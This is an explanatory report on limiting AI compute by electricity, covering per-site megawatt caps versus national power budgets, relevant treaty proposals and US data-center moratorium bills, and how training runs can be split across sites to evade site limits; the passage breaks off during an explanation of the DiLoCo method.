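# Limiting AI compute by electricity: a cap on each data center or a budget for each country

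## Two ways to limit the electricity used for AI

AI models run on specialized chips in data centers, and the chips use electricity both when a company trains a model and when customers use it. An international agreement could therefore limit AI by limiting electricity, with either a cap on each data center or a budget for each country. A country with ten data centers that draw 100 megawatts each would comply with a cap of 100 megawatts per data center, and it would still comply after building forty more like them. If the agreement instead sets a budget for the country, the ten data centers count together and use one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of it.

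A *site limit* bans, licenses or registers any single data center above a stated power, such as 100 megawatts. A *national power budget* caps the total electricity that a country's AI data centers may use. A site limit does not cap the country's total. A country with only a national budget of one gigawatt could use all of it on a single campus, which a 100-megawatt site limit would forbid.

### Why electricity

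People usually propose agreements of this kind because they fear a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI training beyond a certain scale until researchers know how to control much more capable systems. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, assume that the parties will not trust each other. An agreement between rivals has to limit something that each side can check on the other's territory.

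Electricity is a reasonable candidate for a limit because the infrastructure that supplies it is large and slow to build. A truck can carry many chips to a new building, but they are useless there without a power plant, a transmission line and a substation. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a study of whether 23 linked sites could share one very large training run, reports that a 10-gigawatt cluster would need more power than the largest American power plant, the Grand Coulee Dam, can produce. Requests to connect a load above 200 megawatts to the American grid take more than 55 months to process. A country that planned to exceed a power limit using the public grid would have to start years ahead, and its own utilities and other countries' satellites could detect the preparations.

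Data centers can get around the queue by using off-grid power. xAI ran the first stages of its Colossus data center on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power, and Meta did the same at a site called Orion. Epoch AI considered off-grid generation a stopgap and knew of no planned AI data center with more than one gigawatt of it. But a few hundred megawatts is several times the site limit in the example above.

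Electricity is also an indirect measure of AI compute. A meter records how much power a building uses, not what the chips inside are computing. To know how a limit in megawatts would affect AI, one has to convert it into an amount of compute.

### From electricity to computation

Power is the rate at which a data center uses electricity at a given moment, in megawatts or gigawatts. Energy is power added up over time: a 100-megawatt data center that runs at full power for a day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours. Researchers measure a training run, the computation that produces one AI model, in FLOP, which is simply the number of arithmetic operations. The conversion is a multiplication:

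C = P × e × u × t

Here C is the computation in FLOP, P is the power in watts, and t is the time in seconds. The term e is the number of operations the hardware can do at full speed per joule of energy (one watt for one second). Utilization, u, is the share of full speed the training run achieves.

Epoch AI gives figures for all four terms. It starts with a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that draws 132 kilowatts, adds 10% for other computing equipment, and multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and electrical losses, so the site needs about 196 kilowatts per rack. Each rack can do 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which makes e about 1.8 × 10¹² operations per joule. Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks, with a combined speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization and a run of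 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and gets about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Since the formula only multiplies, smaller amounts of power scale down in proportion:

| Power | Speed at full use | Computation in 100 days at 30% utilization | Energy used in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.24 terawatt-hours |
| 1 gigawatt | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.4 terawatt-hours |
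| 10 gigawatts | 2 × 10²² FLOP per second | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 24 terawatt-hours |

Epoch AI estimated the 10-gigawatt run at 100 times the size of the run that trained xAI's Grok 4, the largest to that date. A single 100-megawatt site using the racks in this example could therefore do roughly the computation that went into Grok 4 in 100 days, so a 100-megawatt limit on each site would still allow serious AI training.

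The results are rough, and developers can exploit some of the variation. Epoch AI has seen utilization from 17% to 55%, and that range alone puts the figure for a 100-megawatt site between about 3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer willing to wait 200 days gets twice the computation from the same megawatts, and a power limit does not prevent this. If the limit applies at the site's meter, an operator who cut the multiplier for cooling and losses from 1.35 to 1.1 could power 23% more racks. The value of e differs between kinds of chip and rises as new generations come out, so a limit fixed in megawatts allows more computation every year.

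### Gigawatts or terawatt-hours

Negotiators could write a national power budget in gigawatts or in terawatt-hours a year. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, but a country with a budget of 8.76 terawatt-hours could draw more than one gigawatt for part of the year if it drew less at other times.

A country with a budget of one gigawatt may never draw more than that, so the budget limits its usable capacity. A country with a budget of 8.76 terawatt-hours a year may build 3.65 gigawatts of data centers, run them at full power for 100 days and switch them off until the next year. Both countries can do the same amount of computation in a year, about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP on Epoch AI's figures, because the formula multiplies power by time. But the second country can finish in 100 days a training run that would take the first the whole year. For the rest of the year, it also has 3.65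 gigawatts of idle machines, which it could turn back on as soon as the agreement collapsed.

Epoch AI estimates that the racks for 10 gigawatts cost about $150 billion, so the extra 2.65 gigawatts needed for this speed would cost about $40 billion, not including buildings. A company would be unlikely to leave that much equipment idle for most of the year, but a government that believed it was in a race might. A budget in gigawatts closes the loophole but is harder to track, because inspectors need to know the highest power draw at any moment. For a budget in terawatt-hours, they need only the year's total.

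### What the limit is supposed to hold down

The choice between a cap on each site and a national power budget depends mostly on what negotiators want to limit. They may want to limit the size of the largest training run, on the theory that bigger runs produce more capable and more dangerous models. Scher and colleagues take this view, and their proposed agreement would restrict the scale of new training runs while letting people keep using existing models.

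Negotiators may instead want to limit all the AI work a country can do, including inference (running finished models). The case for this wider aim is that a finished model can do a great deal, and a country with ten times the electric power can run about ten times as many copies. Some of those copies may do AI research. Scher and colleagues themselves warn of a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do such research produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. Much of that research would consist of inference and small experiments, so a rule about the largest training run would not restrict it.

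A cap on each data center limits the largest training run, as long as a run has to stay on one site. It does very little to limit AI computing overall. Fifty sites of 100 megawatts can serve about as many users as one site of five gigawatts, because separate conversations need no connection between the buildings. A national power budget limits training and inference together, but it still allows a single run to use the whole budget. A country with one gigawatt could put all of it into one run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days, ten times what a single 100-megawatt site could do in that time.

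Newer training methods have made the two aims harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI expects that much of a 10-gigawatt cluster's work would be making such attempts and generating text for models to learn from, both of which are easy to spread over many machines. The attempts are inference done for training. An electricity meter cannot distinguish them from ordinary use, so an agreement meant to spare ordinary use would need inspectors, or devices on the chips, to check what the machines were doing.

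### Treaty proposals and talks so far

The main published proposals set their limits in computation or chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight of them. Four focus on verification and don't specify a limit, and none of the other four sets its limit in watts. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would start the ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, and separate proposals by Andrea Miotti's group and Anthony Aguirre would start it at 10²⁷ FLOP.

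Miotti's group and Aguirre also cap the speed of computation, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second respectively. These caps are the closest any of the four comes to a power limit, because speed is power times efficiency (P × e). With Epoch AI's racks, the caps correspond to roughly 5 and 50 megawatts.

An electricity limit could not replace the strictest of these numbers because they are too low. At 30% utilization, a 100-megawatt site with Epoch AI's racks would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours. Scher and colleagues would also require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Since 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts, 16 draw roughly 16 kilowatts, which no one could pick out from a country's electricity records.

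Five of the eight proposals list power monitoring as one way to find data centers that a government has not declared. The idea is that a data center draws a high, steady load day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that power monitoring would help much by itself. A utility can see a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines produce similar loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. A small cluster drawing 100 kilowatts does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

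This objection is strong against using electricity to find hidden data centers, but weaker against using it to limit declared ones. Inspectors who already know that a building holds AI chips need only a reliable reading of its power, not evidence of its purpose. Taking that reading is much less intrusive than the continuing physical access to the chips that Scher and colleagues begin with. It is also less precise, because the formula can convert power only into a rough ceiling on computation.

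Talks between the United States and China have not yet addressed limits. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In Washington that September, they added a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which both governments announced (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear what would count as an incident.

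Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of the reported agreements limits the computing power or electricity either country may use for AI. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

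## How a limit on each data center works

No international agreement contains a site limit yet, but American legislators have drafted several for their own territory. The most useful one to study is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), because it puts into legal language most of what a treaty would need, including how to measure a site's power and which buildings to count together. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers across the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a companion bill in the House in June. The Associated Press thought the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report PBS published as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI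 data center moratorium*.

New York has two more rules of this kind. In June its legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would withhold state permits for a year from new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Instead of acting on the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order in July that set the threshold at 50 megawatts. *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Davis Polk, describes both. Dalban (2026) reported on December 2, in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, that the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk.

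### How Sanders defines an AI data center

Under the definition, a data center's buildings and equipment must stand on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites." The same company, or companies under common control, must own or operate them. The site can have one tenant or several.

A facility that meets these conditions counts as an AI data center if it also passes a use test or a hardware test. It passes the use test if people develop or run AI models there "at scale." It passes the hardware test if its maximum rated capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts and it has a feature typical of AI equipment, either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive 20 kilowatts or more.

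Twenty megawatts is enough to power about 100 of the racks in Epoch AI's example, which hold a little over 7,000 chips. In 100 days at 30% utilization, those chips would do about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the computation that went into Grok 4. Sanders gives no reason in the bill for choosing 20 megawatts. The bill's findings cite job losses, surveillance and warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, but no particular limit follows from any of them.

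### Rated capacity or measured peak

Rated capacity is the most power that a site's equipment can safely carry. Peak load is the most that the site has drawn, and it can be much lower. A company could build a site with 60 megawatts of capacity, fill a third of it with chips and draw 19 megawatts for years. If the rule limited only peak load, the site would comply until the company started using the rest of its capacity. Other countries would lose the warning that years of visible construction normally give.

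Sanders closes this gap by counting a site if either figure is above 20 megawatts. Hochul's order does the same by covering facilities that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts. The New York legislature used peak demand alone. For a data center that hasn't been built, peak demand has to be forecast, usually by the developer.

A capacity rule also has to define which equipment counts. Operators install spare transformers and backup generators so that a single failure does not stop the site, so adding up all the equipment overstates how much power the site can use. If a rule measured only the computing equipment and left out cooling, a "20-megawatt" site could draw 27 megawatts at the meter, using Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.35. Sanders applies the rating to all the buildings and equipment together, so cooling seems to count, but the text doesn't specify how to treat spare equipment. A treaty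 could avoid some of these problems by defining capacity as the power in the site's grid connection contract plus the capacity of any generators that run as a main supply.

Outsiders can check a data center's electrical capacity more easily than its power use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how an analyst can roughly estimate capacity from the substations, rows of generators and cooling equipment visible in commercial satellite images. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study AI computing, had argued in 2024 that such images are of limited use because they do not readily show how many chips a site has, what kind they are or how much power they draw. This is a serious objection to using satellites to enforce a rule on peak load, but a weaker one for a rule on capacity, because much of what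 the analyst needs to see is the electrical equipment outside the building.

### Telling AI from other computing

The hardware test lets an inspector identify an AI data center without looking at any software. AI chips sit close together and produce a lot of heat, so a site full of them tends to need high-power racks and liquid cooling. Epoch AI's example rack draws 132 kilowatts, more than six times Sanders's figure. A weather-forecasting supercomputer or a cryptocurrency mine that submerges its machines in liquid could also meet the test's criteria.

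A developer could also avoid the hardware test by using less powerful racks. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, a rack with 16 H100s draws 16 kilowatts, and fans can cool it. A 100-megawatt building could hold about 6,000 of these racks without meeting the test, as long as the wiring could not deliver 20 kilowatts to any of them. The building would need more floor space and longer cables, and the developer could not use the newest liquid-cooled racks. This is probably too much trouble for a company, but a government that wanted a large training run might accept it.

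Sanders's use test would cover that building, since 100 megawatts of AI chips is clearly "at scale." But he does not define the phrase or give a threshold in megawatts, so it is unclear whether a 500-kilowatt university cluster would count. In the United States, an agency or a court would eventually decide. Under a treaty, each government would decide for its own sites, at least at first. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, which requires the kind of intrusive checking that a limit on electricity was supposed to reduce. A treaty would do better to replace "at scale" with a number of chips.

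The New York legislature's act covers any large data center, whether or not it runs AI, unless a public research institution controls it and uses it for research. Governor Hochul's order has wider exemptions, for facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The law firm Davis Polk lists Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes that share AI computing equipment, among the exempt users.

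These exemptions are reasonable in a law about electricity bills and pollution, but an exemption for research would undermine a treaty about AI. Training a new model is research, so a government could exempt its largest training run by assigning it to a national laboratory.

### Which buildings count together

Every site limit needs an *aggregation rule*, a clause that defines when several buildings or sites count as one facility. Without one, a developer could build a 75-megawatt campus under a 20-megawatt limit by dividing it into five adjacent 15-megawatt halls. Three layouts show how well Sanders's version works. The examples assume that every hall draws 15 megawatts, has liquid cooling and, for now, falls outside the use test.

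The five-hall campus is easy to classify because the halls share a site and an owner, so they form one data center of 75 megawatts. If the owner transferred each hall to a different subsidiary, common control would still join them. A public road through the middle would probably not divide the campus either, because Sanders included "adjacent" sites as well as contiguous ones. The New York act is weaker on this point because it combines commonly owned or controlled facilities "at the same site," as quoted in Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. A developer could argue that land across the road is a different site.

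Now suppose that two unrelated companies each build a 15-megawatt hall on the same plot. The halls share a location but have no owner in common, so under Sanders's text they count as two data centers, both under the limit. If a single company operated both halls, they would count as one. But an AI developer could rent all the chips in both halls and have 30 megawatts for one training run without owning or operating either.

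The word "control" does not clearly solve this. Sanders does not define it. In the text of the act on the New York State Senate website, control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, through voting shares, a contract or some other means. A customer who rents computers can use the machines but usually has no say in how the landlord runs its business. A treaty could address this by also counting sites together when they serve the same customer at the same time. Inspectors would then need to see rental contracts as well as property records.

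Hochul's order treats the same layout differently. As Davis Polk summarizes it, the order covers a group of facilities on the same site or contiguous sites, with no mention of who owns them. Two neighbors with 30 megawatts each could therefore count as a single 60-megawatt data center. This closes the rental loophole for neighboring buildings, but it could unfairly bring a company with a small data center under the moratorium because an unrelated company built another one next door.

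The last layout is two halls 50 kilometers apart, with one owner and a fiber-optic cable between them. They count as one facility if the cable makes them "otherwise connected sites," which it does on a literal reading. But that reading would also make all of Amazon's data centers in the country one facility, because nearly all data centers have fiber connections to the internet. American courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list by looking at the specific words before it, and "contiguous" and "adjacent" are both about physical closeness. On that approach, "connected" would cover two plots joined by a private road or a shared substation, but not the two distant halls. That seems the more likely reading, but no court has ruled on it.

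| Layout | Sanders bill | New York act | New York executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several halls on one plot, one owner | One data center | One data center | One data center |
| Two unrelated owners on one plot | Two, unless one company operates both | Two, unless one company controls both | Probably one |
| Two sites 50 km apart, one owner, fiber link | Unclear, probably two | Two | Two |

Treaty negotiators could not leave the last case to a court. If the treaty used Sanders's wording, each side would probably read "connected" narrowly for its own sites and broadly for the other's. The treaty could instead count sites together when a link above a stated speed joins them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that an agreement might limit data centers' networking as well as their computing capacity. Five of the eight proposals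 that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some restriction on the speed or delay of connections. The right threshold depends on how much data distant sites must exchange to train one model together, and better training methods keep reducing that amount.

### What happens above the limit

Under the Sanders bill, building or upgrading a covered data center may not "commence or proceed," so companies would have to stop projects already under way. The New York act exempts large data centers whose construction has started. Both are poor models for a treaty because neither would shut down a finished data center, however large. A company that had a one-gigawatt campus on the day the ban began could keep it, while a competitor could build nothing above 20 megawatts. A country that was behind on that day would have little reason to sign a treaty with the same rule.

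A limit on data centers can quickly draw requests for exceptions, as it did in Maine. The legislature passed a moratorium until November 2027 on data centers larger than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). She said she supported a pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project at a former mill in the town of Jay (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). Under an international agreement, governments with far larger projects to protect would make similar requests.

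The ban on upgrades is the part of the Sanders bill most worth copying. A megawatt limit allows more computing as chips improve, and the ban would slow that growth. If companies may not replace old chips with better ones, the amount of computing at existing sites stays roughly constant. However, the bill does not define upgrading, and chips fail all the time. A treaty would have to specify whether an operator may replace a dead chip with a newer model, which after a few years may be the only one on sale.

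The bill's enforcement is weak because it states no fine or other penalty for breaking the moratorium. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The department would also publish a quarterly report on the energy use of each covered data center. Hochul's order works only through permits that the state's environmental department has discretion to refuse. Davis Polk told its clients that projects needing only routine state registrations still had "a clear path forward," and local governments can still issue their own permits.

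Sanders also proposed that the United States stop exporting computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the moratorium. Those laws would cover product safety, workers and the environment. A country that adopted only the 20-megawatt rule could therefore still lose its supply of American chips.

The parties to a treaty would have to agree in advance on what happens to a site that exceeds the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address this question in their study, but they point out that putting chips in known facilities has the practical advantage of letting the operator cut the power to all the chips from a single point. A treaty could require a site above the limit to disconnect until its owner had removed the excess equipment, with inspectors present to confirm the removal.

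A law can ban larger data centers and set lighter requirements for smaller ones. The New York act has three levels. A facility counts as a data center from one megawatt. From five megawatts, it must show through a yearly independent audit that enough of its electricity comes from renewable sources, starting with one third in 2030. The permit moratorium begins at 20 megawatts. The treaty proposals by Andrea Miotti's group and Anthony Aguirre similarly require a license at computing speeds well below those at which their bans begin.

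### Where to set the number

Converting these proposals' thresholds into megawatts makes them comparable with the American laws. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. At one kilowatt per chip, the thresholds are as follows.

| Rule | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Rough power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 16 kilowatts |
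| Miotti's group, license | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 100 | 100 kilowatts |
| Aguirre, license | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| Miotti's group, ban | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| Sanders bill, New York act | 20 megawatts | 20,000 | 20 megawatts |
| New York executive order | 50 megawatts | 50,000 | 50 megawatts |
| Aguirre, ban | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 100,000 | 100 megawatts |

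Based on the H100, the two bans correspond to 10 and 100 megawatts. These are twice the 5 and 50 megawatts calculated from Epoch AI's racks, which use newer chips that do about twice as much computation per watt. If a negotiator wanted to hold a site to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and set a 10-megawatt limit based on the H100, a site with the newer chips could do about twice that much computation.

A lower limit is better for restricting training. With the newer racks at 30% utilization, a 10-megawatt site would need 1,000 days, almost three years, to match the computation used to train Grok 4, and more than five years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the point at which Miotti's group and Aguirre would ban a training run. A 10-megawatt limit would therefore achieve much of what their bans would, provided that each run stayed on one site. It would do little to achieve the stricter proposals, because the same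 site would reach Al Ramiah's 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days and Scher's 10²⁴ in two.

A lower limit is harder to verify, because outsiders have to be able to find a site before they can object to it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers down to about 10 megawatts. The main clue is cooling. A 10-megawatt data center with H100s fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but it may need an array of cooling towers normally found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A one-megawatt data center can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a 100-kilowatt data center fits into a 12-meter shipping container.

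The 10-megawatt figure comes from a test of a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built to classify satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true detection limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

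The 10-megawatt figure may be optimistic. A program that recognizes data centers in test images still has to search an entire country, where even a low false-alarm rate would mean wrongly flagging many warehouses and factories. The Federation of American Scientists report concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities and lack clear visual signs. Wasil and colleagues list ways a government could hide a site, such as building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, or placing the data center inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 to 100 megawatts, if a government tries to conceal them.

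The difficulty of inspection also depends on the number of sites. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site in the first group once a year, but covering the second would require an agency more like a tax authority. Both counts include data centers that do no AI work, and the count of sites above 10 megawatts probably left out many company-owned and Chinese facilities. The estimates also predate much of the current building boom. In New York alone, data center projects with a combined demand of nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for a grid connection this July, and more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025. The full amount would be enough for about 240 sites of 50 megawatts, although developers will not build everything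 they have requested.

A domestic law can set a lower size threshold than a treaty can. New York can impose duties on data centers starting at one or five megawatts because operators need permits and utilities know their customers. A rival government has no such access and may not trust records that the other side provides. Arms control treaties have excluded activities that are hard to detect from abroad, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did with underground nuclear tests. A treaty on data centers could similarly ban only sites above a size that satellites can find, with some margin, and rely on declarations and inspections for smaller ones.

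On this evidence, a limit of 20 to 50 megawatts per data center looks more defensible than one of 10, and a limit of one megawatt would depend almost entirely on trust. Negotiators could start near 50 megawatts and lower the limit as detection and chips improved.

### Building just below the limit

A fixed limit gives developers a reason to keep projects just below it. Nine days after Hochul signed her order, Davis Polk advised clients with early-stage projects to consider whether they could restructure them to fall below 50 megawatts, or whether an exemption applied. This is ordinary legal advice, and it doesn't show that anyone has built a data center just under 50 megawatts because of the order.

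A developer who wanted 400 megawatts in New York could build nine separate sites of about 45 megawatts each. The order counts facilities together only if they are on the same site or on contiguous sites, so a strip of someone else's land between the sites might be enough for them to count separately. The developer would have to pay for nine grid connections and nine sets of guards and technicians, but would avoid a pause that could last up to a year, according to *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026).

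A company might also get around the limit by growing in stages. The moratorium in the New York act does not apply to changes to a permit the state has already issued. A company could get approval for 19 megawatts and later ask to change the permit, and the text does not clearly prevent that change from taking the site past 20. Hochul's order covers expansions as well as new construction, and Sanders's rule on rated capacity would apply to a site whose transformers were too large from the start.

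A treaty could discourage this with a low registration threshold. If every site above five megawatts had to register its owner, main customers and network links, the other parties could at least identify nine 45-megawatt sites under one company as a group. Whether they should worry about the group depends on how well nine separate data centers can train one model.

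## Splitting one training run across several sites

*Splitting* means dividing one training run among several sites that are each below the site limit. A developer can declare nine data centers of 45 megawatts each, let inspectors confirm that each draws less than 50 megawatts, and train one model on all 405 megawatts of equipment. This defeats the purpose of the limit, but it is lawful unless the treaty counts the sites together. A developer could also break the treaty by using undeclared sites. Better detection helps against hidden splitting but not lawful splitting, where inspectors already know about every site.

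Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of multi-site training that people often confuse: distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, and decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own computers with no central coordinator. Distributed training is the bigger problem for a site limit, because the organizations with hundreds of megawatts to divide are large companies and governments.

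A limit on the training run itself, like the FLOP thresholds in the treaty proposals, is harder to escape by splitting than a limit on megawatts per site. Under a per-site limit, a developer can split the run openly. A limit on the run counts all its computation wherever the chips are, so the developer would have to hide part of it. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), split training could exceed existing compute thresholds, but at a higher cost than training on one site.

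### How several sites train one model

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them again and again. For each adjustment, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter so that the model predicts the text better. *Data parallelism* divides this work by dividing the text. Suppose that ten equal sites share a batch of one billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each site holds a complete copy of the model, and one step goes like this:

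1. Each site takes a different 100 million tokens from the batch.
2. Each site calculates a gradient from its own tokens.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each site applies the average to its copy, so all ten copies are identical again.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one large site had processed the whole batch, so splitting doesn't make the model worse. Splitting does add the time the sites spend on the exchange, which they have to repeat at every step.

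For years, the delay in sending data between sites was a good reason to keep all the chips together. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, explain that chips in ordinary training work in lockstep, so a single chip 10% slower than the rest slows the entire run by 10%. A signal in optical fiber takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, and network equipment adds more. How much this matters depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. A 43-millisecond delay would slow training severely if the sites had to exchange data every 50 milliseconds, but by less than 1% if they exchanged it every five seconds.

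Developers also divide the model itself by giving chips different layers or different parts of one calculation. These methods usually need faster and more frequent communication, so a developer with several large sites would normally use them inside each site and use data parallelism between sites.

### A ten-gigawatt run on 23 sites

The most detailed public design for a split run is Epoch AI's, from October 2025. The researchers chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The plant with the most to spare, in Maryland, produces about 2% of the electricity it could in a year. A data center next to each plant would give the developer 10 gigawatts in total, and 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber would join the sites in a ring.

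The design depends on the time between exchanges. A developer can lengthen that time by using bigger batches, but beyond a certain size, extra text hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments and put that size at 1.1 billion tokens for a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The run would then need about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to complete a step about every five seconds, and Epoch AI allowed another 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange.

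Distance accounts for little of the 250 milliseconds, since light travels 4,800 kilometers of fiber in 24 milliseconds. Sending the data takes longer. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), which takes about 190 milliseconds to send over a link of 6 petabits per second. The whole exchange takes a little under 220 milliseconds. Even if every chip sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most 105 days instead of 100. In practice, the sites could shorten the delay by sending part of the gradient while still calculating the rest.

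A link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the large transatlantic cable MAREA, would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI estimated $290 million for the fiber and its installation and $120 million for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, not counting the racks.

All 23 sites would exceed a 100-megawatt limit, the smallest by a factor of three, but the same reasoning applies to smaller sites. If a developer split a one-gigawatt run across ten 100-megawatt sites and Epoch AI's other assumptions held, the model would have about 23 trillion parameters and each step would take a little over eight seconds. Links of just under one petabit per second would keep the delay to 5%. In WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), the data center company WhiteFiber advertises a link of 0.136 petabits per second between data centers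 83 kilometers apart. Seven such links between each pair of neighboring sites would be enough. A 100-megawatt limit would therefore delay a developer who could lay its own fiber by about five days.

### Why companies still prefer one campus

Companies keep planning enormous campuses even though splitting a training run is cheap. The developer Crusoe, for example, has designed a site in Wyoming that could grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to choose a single campus whenever they can get one, and gives several reasons. Each long-distance link adds another possible point of failure, and engineers have to coordinate work and save progress across many sites. The company needs workers, materials and local permits at every site, plus separate permits for any fiber route that crosses state lines. The next advance in training might also require more communication between chips,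 which would favor companies that had built a single campus.

Companies have other reasons to use several sites, even without a treaty. Utilities often prefer several medium-sized customers in different regions to one giant customer that might go bankrupt. American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centers from existing spare capacity if the data centers agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year. Epoch AI forecast that companies would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and would split clusters larger than 10 gigawatts.

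Companies' preference for single campuses is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under a site limit. Splitting a run is a nuisance when they can build one big campus instead, but a treaty would remove that option. A developer would then have to choose between splitting the run and training a smaller model. Network suppliers are already preparing for more splitting. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join AI clusters across regions.

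### Training over slower connections

Epoch AI's design needs fiber that the developer controls. *Low-communication training* works over much slower links because the sites exchange data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication," which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

In DiLoCo, the sites start with identical copies of the model, and each site then trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, often between 30 and 500. By the end, the copies have drifted apart. Each site subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences:

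Δ = average over all sites of (θ_start − θ_site)

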